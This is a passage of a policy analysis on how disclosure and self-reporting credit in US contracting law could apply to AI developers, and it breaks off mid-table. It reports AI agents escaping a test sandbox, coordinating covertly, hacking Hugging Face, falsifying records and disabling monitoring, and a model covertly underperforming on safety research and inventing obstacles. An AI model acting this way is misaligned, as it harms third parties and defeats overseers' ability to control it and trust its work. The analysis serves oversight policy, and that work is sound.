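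The main penalty for failing to disclose is suspension from government contracts or debarment, which is a longer ban. An agency can impose either if a principal (an owner, director or senior manager) knowingly fails to make a timely disclosure, including of significant overpayments. This applies to every government contractor, even one whose contract is too small to include the disclosure clause, until three years after the final payment. Because the penalty depends on what a principal knew, senior managers have some reason to avoid finding out about violations. The internal control system is supposed to prevent this, but not every company is required to have one.

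### How the clause fared in the 2025 and 2026 overhaul

An executive order in April 2025 directed officials to keep only the parts of the FAR that are required by statute or needed for sound purchasing. The revised text, *FAR Overhaul*, retains the disclosure duty for contracts expected to exceed $7.5 million, up from $5 million in 2008, and to last at least 120 days. According to the law firm Taft's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Has Begun*, officials reworded the clause to make clear that disclosure is mandatory.

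The officials kept more than Congress had required. As critics pointed out in 2008, the Loophole Act did not mention civil false claims, inspectors general or debarment for failing to disclose. All three remain in the scheme, even though the overhaul was meant to remove such requirements unless they were essential.

Virtually all agencies adopted the revised text as an interim measure, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*. On June 23, 2026, the government proposed a permanent rule. It would keep the requirements for contractors' codes of conduct, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026). The wider overhaul was still under way on October 1, according to Federal News Network's *In ‘unusual arrangement,’ Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026).

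### What a contractor still gains by disclosing

One critic of the 2008 rule argued against relying on a duty alone, because a company that has committed a violation may escape punishment if it stays silent but probably will not if it discloses. The councils answered that the rule removed none of the existing incentives to disclose. For instance, an agency deciding whether to debar a company would still count a disclosure in its favor, even though the disclosure was compulsory.

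The False Claims Act offers a more definite credit. A court can reduce triple damages to double if the company gave the government everything it knew within 30 days of learning of the violation, cooperated fully, and came forward before any legal action had begun and without knowing of an investigation. Under guidelines from 2019, the Justice Department can settle for less than double damages, but not for less than full compensation for the government's losses.

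In criminal cases, a company can lose credit for disclosing a violation because it had a duty to disclose it. In a 2023 policy, the US attorneys' offices, which bring most federal prosecutions, declined to treat a disclosure as voluntary if a regulation or contract already required it. A contractor that obeyed the FAR clause could therefore miss the leniency available to a company with no such duty. The policy partly undercuts what the councils said in 2008.

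### Disclosures before and after 2008

The available figures from after 2008 are not directly comparable with the earlier counts. The Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG 2023) reported that the department recovered more than $44.5 million in fiscal 2022 from contractor disclosures and its hotline together. The voluntary program had recovered about $26 million a year up to 1994, excluding the disputed $75 million. Consumer prices more than doubled in between, and the recent figure includes the hotline, so there is no sign that compulsory disclosure increased the money recovered. Recoveries are also a poor measure of disclosure, since companies may disclose more while committing less fraud.

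Charging labor or materials to the wrong contract accounted for 57 of the 129 cases closed by 1994, or 44 percent. From fiscal 2015 to 2019, 72 percent of contractor disclosures concerned labor charges alone, according to Washington Technology's *What you need to know as DOD ramps up procurement fraud investigations* (2021). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the older one includes materials and covers only closed cases. Still, compulsory disclosure evidently brings in many timesheet violations, much as EPA's voluntary policy brought in paperwork violations. A company can find a false timesheet fairly easily and blame it on one employee, whereas a fraud that involves senior managers is harder to find and much more damaging to admit.

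### Rewarding disclosure or punishing silence

In Kaplow and Shavell's reporting condition, a credit reduces the sanction a violator faces if it reports, and a penalty for silence increases the sanction it faces if it is caught.

Suppose a contractor's false bills have cost the government $1 million, and the contractor would pay triple damages if caught. The table shows how likely detection must be before disclosure costs the contractor less than concealment. In the second row, the government also debars a contractor it catches concealing the violation, and debarment costs the contractor $17 million in lost profit.

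| | Pays double damages after disclosing | Pays only the $1 million loss after disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| No extra penalty for silence | 67% | 33% |
| Debarment for silence | 10% | 5% |

Debarment has a much larger effect here than the credit, but only if the contractor believes that the government would use it and that disclosing a violation will not lead to debarment for the violation itself. An agency may be reluctant to ban a supplier it cannot easily replace, and in 1985 the Defense Department spent 70 percent of its contract money on 100 companies. The agency also has to prove that a principal knew of the violation. A credit requires no such proof, because the company supplies the evidence itself.

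A duty to disclose can also produce a flood of trivial reports, and it gives a company no reason to look for violations it doesn't know about. But a credit for self-reporting, without a duty, leaves companies free to stay silent.

Most working schemes combine compulsory reporting with credit for voluntary reporting. DOE requires accident reports and also takes voluntary reports through its Noncompliance Tracking System (NTS), while EPA gives credit only for violations found outside the monitoring that the law already requires. A regulator can reasonably require a company to report a fire, because it can define a fire in advance and later prove that the company knew about it. It is much harder to require a company to notice a weakness that nobody has seen, so a reward for looking is more useful for hidden weaknesses.

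### Hazards that break no rule

The FAR clause would not have required MCS to disclose the crane lifts at Portsmouth. Using an overdue crane broke a safety rule, but it was not fraud or bribery, and it would have become a false claim only if the company had knowingly misled the government to get paid. The clause is even less useful where no safety rule exists. An AI developer does not commit a crime by discovering that its model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, so if it has told the government nothing false, the clause does not require it to disclose the discovery.

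Government buyers sometimes require disclosure because of a hazard, as DOE does for dangerous defects in its nuclear facilities. According to DoD OIG's *Contractor Disclosure Program*, defense contractors can report suspected counterfeit parts to the office that receives fraud disclosures, but are still separately required to enter them in a database shared by government and industry. A company that bought a counterfeit part in good faith can report it without admitting wrongdoing, which removes one of the main reasons to stay silent.

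A duty to disclose hazards is harder to write than a duty to disclose fraud or bribery. Fraud and bribery have legal definitions that courts have tested for decades, while the buyer has to decide for itself which hazards count. If its definition is vague, contractors will either report everything or argue that nothing qualifies. The buyer also needs to hear about hazards sooner. The government can still recover its money after a contractor spends weeks establishing whether an invoice was false, but people may be hurt while the contractor establishes whether a system already in use is dangerous.

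## What happened when AI developers disclosed failures in 2026

California, New York and the European Union have each tried to define the AI hazards that a developer must report to the government. None promises a smaller fine to a developer that reports itself. The rules had an early test in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems. An agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction.

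### What developers must report

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, these incidents include serious harm caused by tampering with a model, a catastrophic risk that materializes, and a loss of control that injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, even if no one is injured, but only if the behavior shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to produce it.

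The report can be short. Under the law, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, it includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. California exempted these reports from its public records law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million and limited the heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as in California.

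In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay." The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets deadlines for these reports. Developers that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

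| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main triggers | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls | Close to California's | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days under the code, from learning that the model was involved |
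| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Credit for self-reporting | None | None | None for general-purpose models |

In the two states, this is partly because there is little for a credit to reduce. A developer can be fined for failing to report an incident or for making false statements about its risks, but an incident is not in itself a violation. Like debarment under the federal contracting rules, the fines penalize failure to disclose, and they are small for companies of this size. New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes in New York "modest."

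The EU does reward self-reporting in another part of the same law. When national authorities fine companies over other AI systems, Article 99 requires them to consider whether the company notified them of the violation. Article 101, which covers fines on developers of general-purpose models, has no such factor, although the European Commission must consider any commitments the developer made under the code. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has also said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That doesn't reduce the fine if the Commission then finds a violation.

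### Who found the break-in

OpenAI was running an internal test of its agents' hacking ability. It had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to try to cheat on the test.

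OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage, and fixes the problems it knows about |
| July 8 | With testing under way again, agents set up a new message board |
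| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly reports the break-in |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity on its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face found the break-in and had already stopped it when the two companies' security teams made contact, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first statement. OpenAI says it discovered its agents' role through its own monitoring.

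Other accounts give OpenAI less credit. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not know about the attack until Hugging Face published its post. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's published account says instead that OpenAI notified Hugging Face. Even on that account, the public knew about the break-in four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

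On July 28, OpenAI said its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. By then it was under pressure to say more, and executives at other AI companies were asking for details (Fortune, 2026). At a security conference in early August, OpenAI staff traced the origins of the break-in to May 7 (Fortune, 2026). The full technical report came out on August 26.

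### Whether OpenAI had to tell anyone

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. No one died or was injured, and KQED reads the law as excluding safety tests of this kind.

Whether the exclusion applied is open to argument. It covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, but OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. The agents' escape and secret cooperation were not part of the test. Some agents also worked on ways to falsify records of their actions. California could have argued that this was deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, though it would also have needed to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It relied on older laws when it sued OpenAI in November.

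The EU's code fits the case better because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately and does not require that anyone be hurt. However, the break-in happened three weeks before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

The starting point of a deadline would also have mattered. A deadline that ran from when OpenAI understood what its agents had done would have started on July 20. Under EPA's standard, a deadline runs from when there are reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. For the agents' escape, that would have been late May, when OpenAI's staff first saw them reach the internet. The late May start would not have applied to the break-in that followed.

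### A self-disclosing event

DOE would almost certainly treat the break-in as a self-disclosing event, because OpenAI's report suggests the company could reasonably have found the underlying problem first. A team had seen warning signs about six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant those signs were. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

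The July 5 repairs resemble the narrow correction that lost MCS its credit in the crane case. OpenAI removed exposed credentials, closed a known gap and rebuilt the affected service, but the agents found new ways around the restrictions by July 8. The rebuild also erased the first message board, which OpenAI's leaders had not yet recognized as a problem. The European Commission advised developers to record relevant information before a serious incident happens because such evidence is easily lost, as happened here.

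OpenAI later went further. It now requires monitoring for all comparable tests and has clarified who must respond to a warning and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI also delayed some of its most advanced training, at what it called significant cost. These measures address management failures as well as technical ones, so they could earn a reduction for corrective action under DOE's policy. Full credit would be harder to justify because OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

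OpenAI has a better claim to credit for the additional cases it announced on July 28, because it found them by reviewing its own records and the owners of those accounts may never have noticed. DOE can spare a contractor further enforcement in such cases, but no one had given OpenAI a comparable assurance.

### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two outside groups to study the agents' behavior: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's first statement had said they were after the test's solutions.

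The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned for two days, but invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. It gave them more than a thousand full records of agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing to analyze the material.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation, which covered only June 26 to July 13. That period left out both the warning signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems. The investigation also did not cover how OpenAI had handled the incident or what it planned to fix. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they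 noted it.

They also said they worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected "judgment calls" in drafting and editing, although they stood by their conclusions. An investigator who depends on a company's invitation has to consider how a report will affect future invitations. DOE's enforcement officers can be lenient for other reasons, but they don't need a contractor's permission to investigate.

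### Penalties for the conduct and costs of disclosing it

California filed its suit on November 16 under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem and that the company had been open about it.

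California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. The state also asks for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the defendants would together owe $400,000. It could count many more, for example by treating each misleading statement as a violation. Giving up profits and making the ordered changes could cost OpenAI much more than the fine.

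The consequences of disclosure are only those that OpenAI would have avoided by saying nothing on July 21. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was reconstructing it, so there was a good chance that someone would have traced it to OpenAI. Most of the legal trouble over the break-in itself is therefore probably a consequence of the conduct. OpenAI also had to make repairs and delay training whether or not it told anyone, so those are consequences of the conduct too.

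Outsiders were much less likely to discover the failures in OpenAI's other disclosures. According to Boone, the state cites OpenAI's October report on disabled monitoring and a research report a month later that found more capable models harder to supervise. OpenAI chose to publish both, and the state is using them as evidence that the company's safety promises were deceptive. Disclosure itself put OpenAI at a disadvantage, since a company that had found the same problems and kept quiet would not have supplied this evidence.

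The state also faults OpenAI for disclosing too little. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to Xinhua. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. If a court accepts this, part of any remedy will be for concealment. OpenAI made its admission to investigators during a state investigation, so it would earn no credit as a voluntary disclosure under any of the schemes in earlier sections.

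In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena that month in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as well as OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. According to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

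The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of the same two companies as soon as December, Reuters reported on December 4, 2026, citing Bloomberg. Both had disclosed that their agents escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

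In July, KQED reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to have publicly disclosed such failures, and warned that silence from the others did not mean they had none. METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Yet the best-known investigations are of the two companies that came forward. Other factors may explain this. Both have some of the most capable models, and OpenAI's agents harmed a company that had done nothing wrong. The Federal Trade Commission also said that people at other AI companies had received demands for testimony. Still, a third developer deciding whether to disclose an escape could reasonably conclude that companies that stayed silent had fared better so far.

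None of these proceedings had led to a fine by early December 2026. Up to then, the developers had mostly faced legal work, repairs, delay and damage to their reputations, and a credit against a fine would not have reduced any of these.

### Two disclosures under less pressure

On November 4, 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles while helping with some safety research. The company then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the tasks described as safety research and 16 percent in the others, without saying that it was holding back. An earlier model showed essentially no such gap.

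This is a good example of self-identification. OpenAI's own staff noticed the problem, which its automated monitors had mostly missed. No one outside the company had been harmed, and an outsider would have struggled to find the problem. The company linked the behavior to the model's ethical doubts about the work but did not find the exact cause. DOE would probably give a contractor in that position credit for finding and reporting the problem, but little for correcting it.

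OpenAI did not risk a fine, however, because poor work on a research task does not break the safety rules in any of the three laws unless it meets California's test for deception. OpenAI gained no legal benefit from publishing, and it gave critics and plaintiffs more material to use against it. It may have had other reasons to disclose, such as its reputation among researchers or a wish to warn other developers. As the legal risk of disclosure rises, developers will probably be less willing to disclose for those reasons.

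In October, Anthropic disclosed how its model Claude Mythos 5 had behaved in a test that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran in July. The model had internet access, and its cybersecurity safeguards were off. It acted against a real software project and tried to deceive the project's maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

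No accident forced Anthropic to publish, but the institute had run the test and published its own study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), that month. Anthropic was examining conduct that a government body had on record, so DOE would give Anthropic no credit for identifying it. DOE could still give credit for a thorough analysis of the causes.

The institute supplied some of that analysis itself. It replayed the scenario and found that the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. Newer Claude models did attack less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better results may overstate the improvement in real use. A regulator would need to determine whether they do before giving credit for a correction.

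The OpenAI case is the more useful precedent for a government buyer because the government would probably not have learned about GPT-6 Astra's poor safety work if OpenAI had not reported it. The UK institute could detect Claude's conduct itself because it was running the test.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have since let outside evaluators work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

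*California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, including METR, on the day California sued it. Each group works within an agreed scope. OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that the groups can publish independently, but that it can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

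These arrangements should make concealment riskier, but how much riskier depends heavily on the evaluators' right to publish. Suppose an incident has a 10 percent chance of becoming public without evaluators, and evaluators inside the company would notice it 40 percent of the time. If they publish everything they notice, the chance of exposure rises to 46 percent. If redactions and limits on scope keep half of what they notice from the public, it rises only to 28 percent.

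That difference can decide whether a company discloses. Suppose disclosure would cost it $2 million and exposure after concealment would cost $5 million. If the chance of exposure is 46 percent, concealment costs $2.3 million on average, so the company does better to disclose. If the chance is 28 percent, the average cost falls to $1.4 million, and the company does better to keep quiet.

Evaluators can also find problems that the company has not noticed. This weakens the advantage of not looking for problems, which Pfaff and Sanchirico identified in their model of self-auditing. But a company worried about what evaluators might find could give them a narrow scope, as OpenAI did in August when it left out the warning signs from May.

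Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government and have legal authority to be there, while METR needs Anthropic's agreement. Close contact also risks weakening oversight, as the FAA supervisor's conduct at Southwest showed and as METR's caution in drafting the August report suggests.

Delaying publication weakens deterrence less than redacting the report does, because the company still expects the incident to become public. The delay is a bigger problem for anyone exposed to the hazard in the meantime. Hugging Face needed to know about the agents in July, and a careful public report in late August would have been too late to help it stop them.

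## A disclosure clause for an AI developer under public contract

A federal agency that buys AI can write disclosure duties into its contracts without waiting for Congress. It can also offer the developer something in return, which the incident laws in California and New York do not. The clause in this section is hypothetical. Some of its terms come from DOE, EPA, FAA or recent AI proposals, and the rest are new and untested.

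### Published proposals

Two proposals combine a duty to report with some protection for those who do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that AI developers could be required to report harmful events, while other companies that use their models report voluntarily. It adds that such systems may work better with safe harbors, which are promises not to punish people for what they report. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) recommends requiring India's telecommunications companies to report high-risk incidents and giving liability protection for reports made in good faith.

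Other proposals concern outsiders who test AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that independent auditors verify a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practices. It found that, as of December 2025, evaluators depended on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. The safe harbors in *FLARE-AI* (2026) protect outside researchers who responsibly report security flaws, but not developers that report themselves.

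According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic has proposed a draft bill that would require registered evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about certain imminent risks within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. AI companies could pay the evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the results.

### What federal agreements ask for now

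The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many federal agencies use, has drafted the most detailed terms. Its *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), published on June 17, is a request for comments, not a final rule. The draft would apply when a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, processes government data, but it would exempt models built into common commercial products such as word processors.

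*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes several duties to notify the government under a proposed GSA contract clause. A contractor that knows a company in its supply chain is not following the clause would have 72 hours to report it. A contractor that identifies a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails would have seven days to report the change. The contractor would have to pass the relevant duties on to the model's developer, even if the developer has no contract with the government.

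If the contractor broke certain terms, the agency could end the contract. It could also charge the contractor for part of the cost of removing the system, but only if it had first given written notice and the contractor had failed to fix the problem. This protection is useful, but it gives a contractor no reason to report its own violations, because one that the agency catches gets the same chance to fix the problem. Letson and colleagues mention no credit for self-reporting.

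The seven-day notice also depends on a change to the model. If a developer discovers that a model it has supplied for months can help someone make a pathogen, the duty would not clearly apply, because the model has not changed.

Other federal agreements are voluntary. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as self-regulation. Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. None of the dated commitments requires the companies to tell the government what the auditors find.

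The administration also has a framework for testing new models. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the order behind it asks companies to show powerful models to the government before releasing them. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell whether it rewards disclosure.

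### Failures and capabilities

A safety failure may breach the contract, as when a developer promised to monitor its agents and then discovers that the monitoring was off for a month. The agency can reduce the developer's fee for the breach, but by less if the developer reported it. DOE's credit for self-reporting fits this case well.

A developer can discover a dangerous capability in its model without having breached its contract. Suppose new tests show that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, but the developer has kept every promise in the contract. It owes no penalty, so a 50 percent reduction gives it no reason to report the capability. Reporting could still reduce its sales or delay its next product.

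The contract would need different terms for such a finding. It would have to require the developer to report the finding, not count the finding itself as a fault, and penalize the developer only for failing to report it. DOE already has a rule much like this for its nuclear facilities.

### When a nuclear safety analysis may be wrong

A DOE contractor cannot start up a new nuclear facility of the more hazardous kinds until DOE has approved its safety basis. The safety basis consists of an analysis of what could go wrong and the controls the contractor relies on to prevent it.

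The analysis can turn out to be wrong even if everyone has followed it. Engineers may find a mistake in a calculation, or count two pumps in a building where the analysis describes three. Under 10 CFR 830.203, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020), a contractor that learns of a potential inadequacy must:

1. put or keep the facility in a safe condition;
2. notify DOE;
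3. determine whether there is an "unreviewed safety question," and promptly tell DOE the answer;
4. send DOE an evaluation of the situation's safety before lifting any restrictions.

An unreviewed safety question exists if an accident could be more likely or more harmful than the analysis assumes, if a new kind of accident could happen, or if the analysis may be inadequate in some other way. The contractor has to follow every step, even at a facility with relatively low hazards.

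The Department of Energy's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022) recommends that a contractor take no more than seven days to decide whether its safety analysis is potentially inadequate, and no more than seven more to determine whether there is an unreviewed safety question. If there is one, the contractor should normally finish the safety evaluation within 30 days. A credible reason to doubt the analysis is enough to declare it potentially inadequate, and the contractor should not delay the declaration to work out how wrong the analysis is.

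If the answer is no, the contractor can lift its restrictions after sending DOE the evaluation. If the answer is yes, DOE has to approve the evaluation, and the contractor must either correct the facility or get approval for a new analysis. In the meantime, the contractor can ask to keep operating with extra precautions. The restrictions can be narrow, such as posting people to watch for fire while a fire protection system is in doubt.

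DOE does not treat these reports as admissions of fault. The guide advises that evaluating a potential inadequacy "should not be construed as a judgment of inappropriate contractor performance," although failing to evaluate one properly may count against the contractor. Under a policy attached to the rule, DOE also does not penalize a contractor for the content of a safety basis that DOE has approved, unless the supporting information was incomplete or inaccurate. But DOE can fine a contractor that ignores the reporting duty, because doing so breaks a nuclear safety rule.

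An AI contract could work the same way. The developer would write an analysis of what its model can do, what harm could result and which safeguards prevent it, and the agency would approve the analysis. If the developer later discovered a dangerous capability, it would have to report it because the discovery casts doubt on the analysis, even though the discovery is not a breach.

Nuclear engineers have far more experience of writing such an analysis than AI developers do. No discovery could contradict a vague analysis, so the duty to disclose would never apply. The AI analysis would need specific assumptions that a test could disprove, such as that the model cannot complete a named set of laboratory planning tasks. DOE's guide allows a week just to decide whether there may be a problem, but OpenAI's agents got around a repair in only three days in July, so the first notice from an AI developer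 would have to come sooner.

### The terms of the clause

| Term | Safety failure | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must report | A breach of the contract's safety terms, or a loss of control over a model | Evidence that a model may be able to do something the approved analysis assumes it cannot |
| First notice | 24 hours if people are in danger, otherwise 72 hours | The same |
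| Safety evaluation | 30 days | 30 days |
| Deduction from the fee | A base amount, set by severity | None |
| Credit | Up to 50 percent for finding and reporting, and up to 50 percent for correction | Not needed |
| Payment for searching | Yes, whatever the search finds | Yes, whatever the search finds |
| Concealment | A further deduction for each day after the notice was due | The same |

The disclosure duty covers the model the agency uses, other versions of it, and the internal models the developer uses to build or test it. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit can clear a company's best-known system and miss a riskier one. GSA's draft is narrower, and a developer might charge more for this broader duty or refuse to sign.

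**Deadlines.** The 24-hour limit comes from California's law, the 72-hour limit from New York's law and GSA's draft, and the 30 days from DOE's guide. As under EPA's policy, the time starts when the developer has reasonable grounds to suspect a problem. The developer must also immediately warn anyone outside the company who is exposed. The break-in at Hugging Face prompted this last term, which is new.

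**Immediate safeguards.** When the developer gives notice, it restricts the model, for example by blocking one subject or cutting off an agent's internet access. It keeps the restrictions until it has submitted its evaluation. If the danger is real, the agency must also approve lifting them. Within a week, the agency checks the system's logs to confirm that the restrictions are in place. The clause requires this check because FAA accepted Southwest's signed statement and the aircraft kept flying.

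According to Letson and colleagues, GSA's draft prohibits models from refusing requests because of a contractor's own discretionary policies. A developer that blocked dangerous answers could therefore be in breach, so the disclosure clause has to exempt safeguards that the developer imposes under it.

**Graded credit.** The clause uses DOE's percentages and, like DOE, gives no identification credit when an event reveals a failure that the developer could reasonably have found. Its one change is that a developer that reports a failure but corrects it badly loses the correction credit and keeps the reporting credit. At DOE, poor correction can cancel the benefit of reporting.

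**Payment for searching.** Each year the developer and the agency agree on a search plan, including which models to test and how many hours to spend. The agency pays the developer for completing the plan, whatever the search finds, because paying for each discovery would encourage exaggeration. To catch a developer that makes little effort, independent testers could give its search team a model with a hidden flaw and see whether the team finds it. The DOE, EPA and FAA disclosure schemes include no comparable payment.

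**Daily deductions for concealment.** The Department of Energy can impose civil penalties because Congress authorized them in 1988. An agency cannot create such a penalty by contract, and American courts generally refuse to enforce contract charges meant to punish. A safer design is a daily fee that the developer earns by complying and does not earn for any day of concealment. For worse cases, the agency can end the contract, a remedy the department's enforcement rules also include.

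**Independent testing.** Testers choose their own tests without warning the developer, much as GSA's draft would let the government keep its benchmarks secret. The developer cannot veto the testers' reports to the agency, and the testers' pay does not depend on the results. They test again after significant changes because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* points out, adding a tool or relaxing a filter can make an audited system more dangerous. The agency can also demand written answers to specific questions, as DOE can. DOE requires the person answering to swear that the answers are complete and to list anything withheld as legally privileged.

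**Employees.** Anyone at the developer can report directly to the agency. A developer that retaliates breaches the contract and loses its credit for that event. If an employee reports first, the developer can still earn credit by reporting on time and before the agency contacts it. Without that rule, managers could blame the employee for the lost money.

**The fee decision.** An official outside the program that bought the AI decides how much credit the developer gets for reporting a failure, and a second official approves the decision. If the developer earns full credit, the agency may not reduce its other fees or its performance rating because of that failure, though it may still reduce them for late or poor work. DOE has no such rule.

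### A worked example with an invented fee pool

Suppose a contract has a safety fee pool of $10 million a year. All figures in this example are invented. The developer receives $1 million for completing the agreed search, which costs it $600,000, and the other $9 million for complying with the safety terms.

One of the developer's agents can switch off its own monitoring, which breaches the contract. The search would reveal this, and the repair would cost $300,000. The base deduction is $2 million. If the developer conceals the failure for 60 days before the testers find it, the developer loses the $2 million, $100,000 for each day of concealment, and its $1 million search payment. If the developer never searched and the testers find the failure, it repairs the agent thoroughly, earns the correction credit and loses $1 million.

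Suppose the search instead reveals a dangerous capability. There is no base deduction and no repair, but the restrictions on the model cost the developer $3 million in lost business, whether the developer or the testers discover the capability. The table shows how much the developer keeps on average, after its costs, if the testers have a 10 or 50 percent chance of finding the problem.

| | Failure, 10% | Failure, 50% | Capability, 10% | Capability, 50% |
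|---|---|---|---|---|
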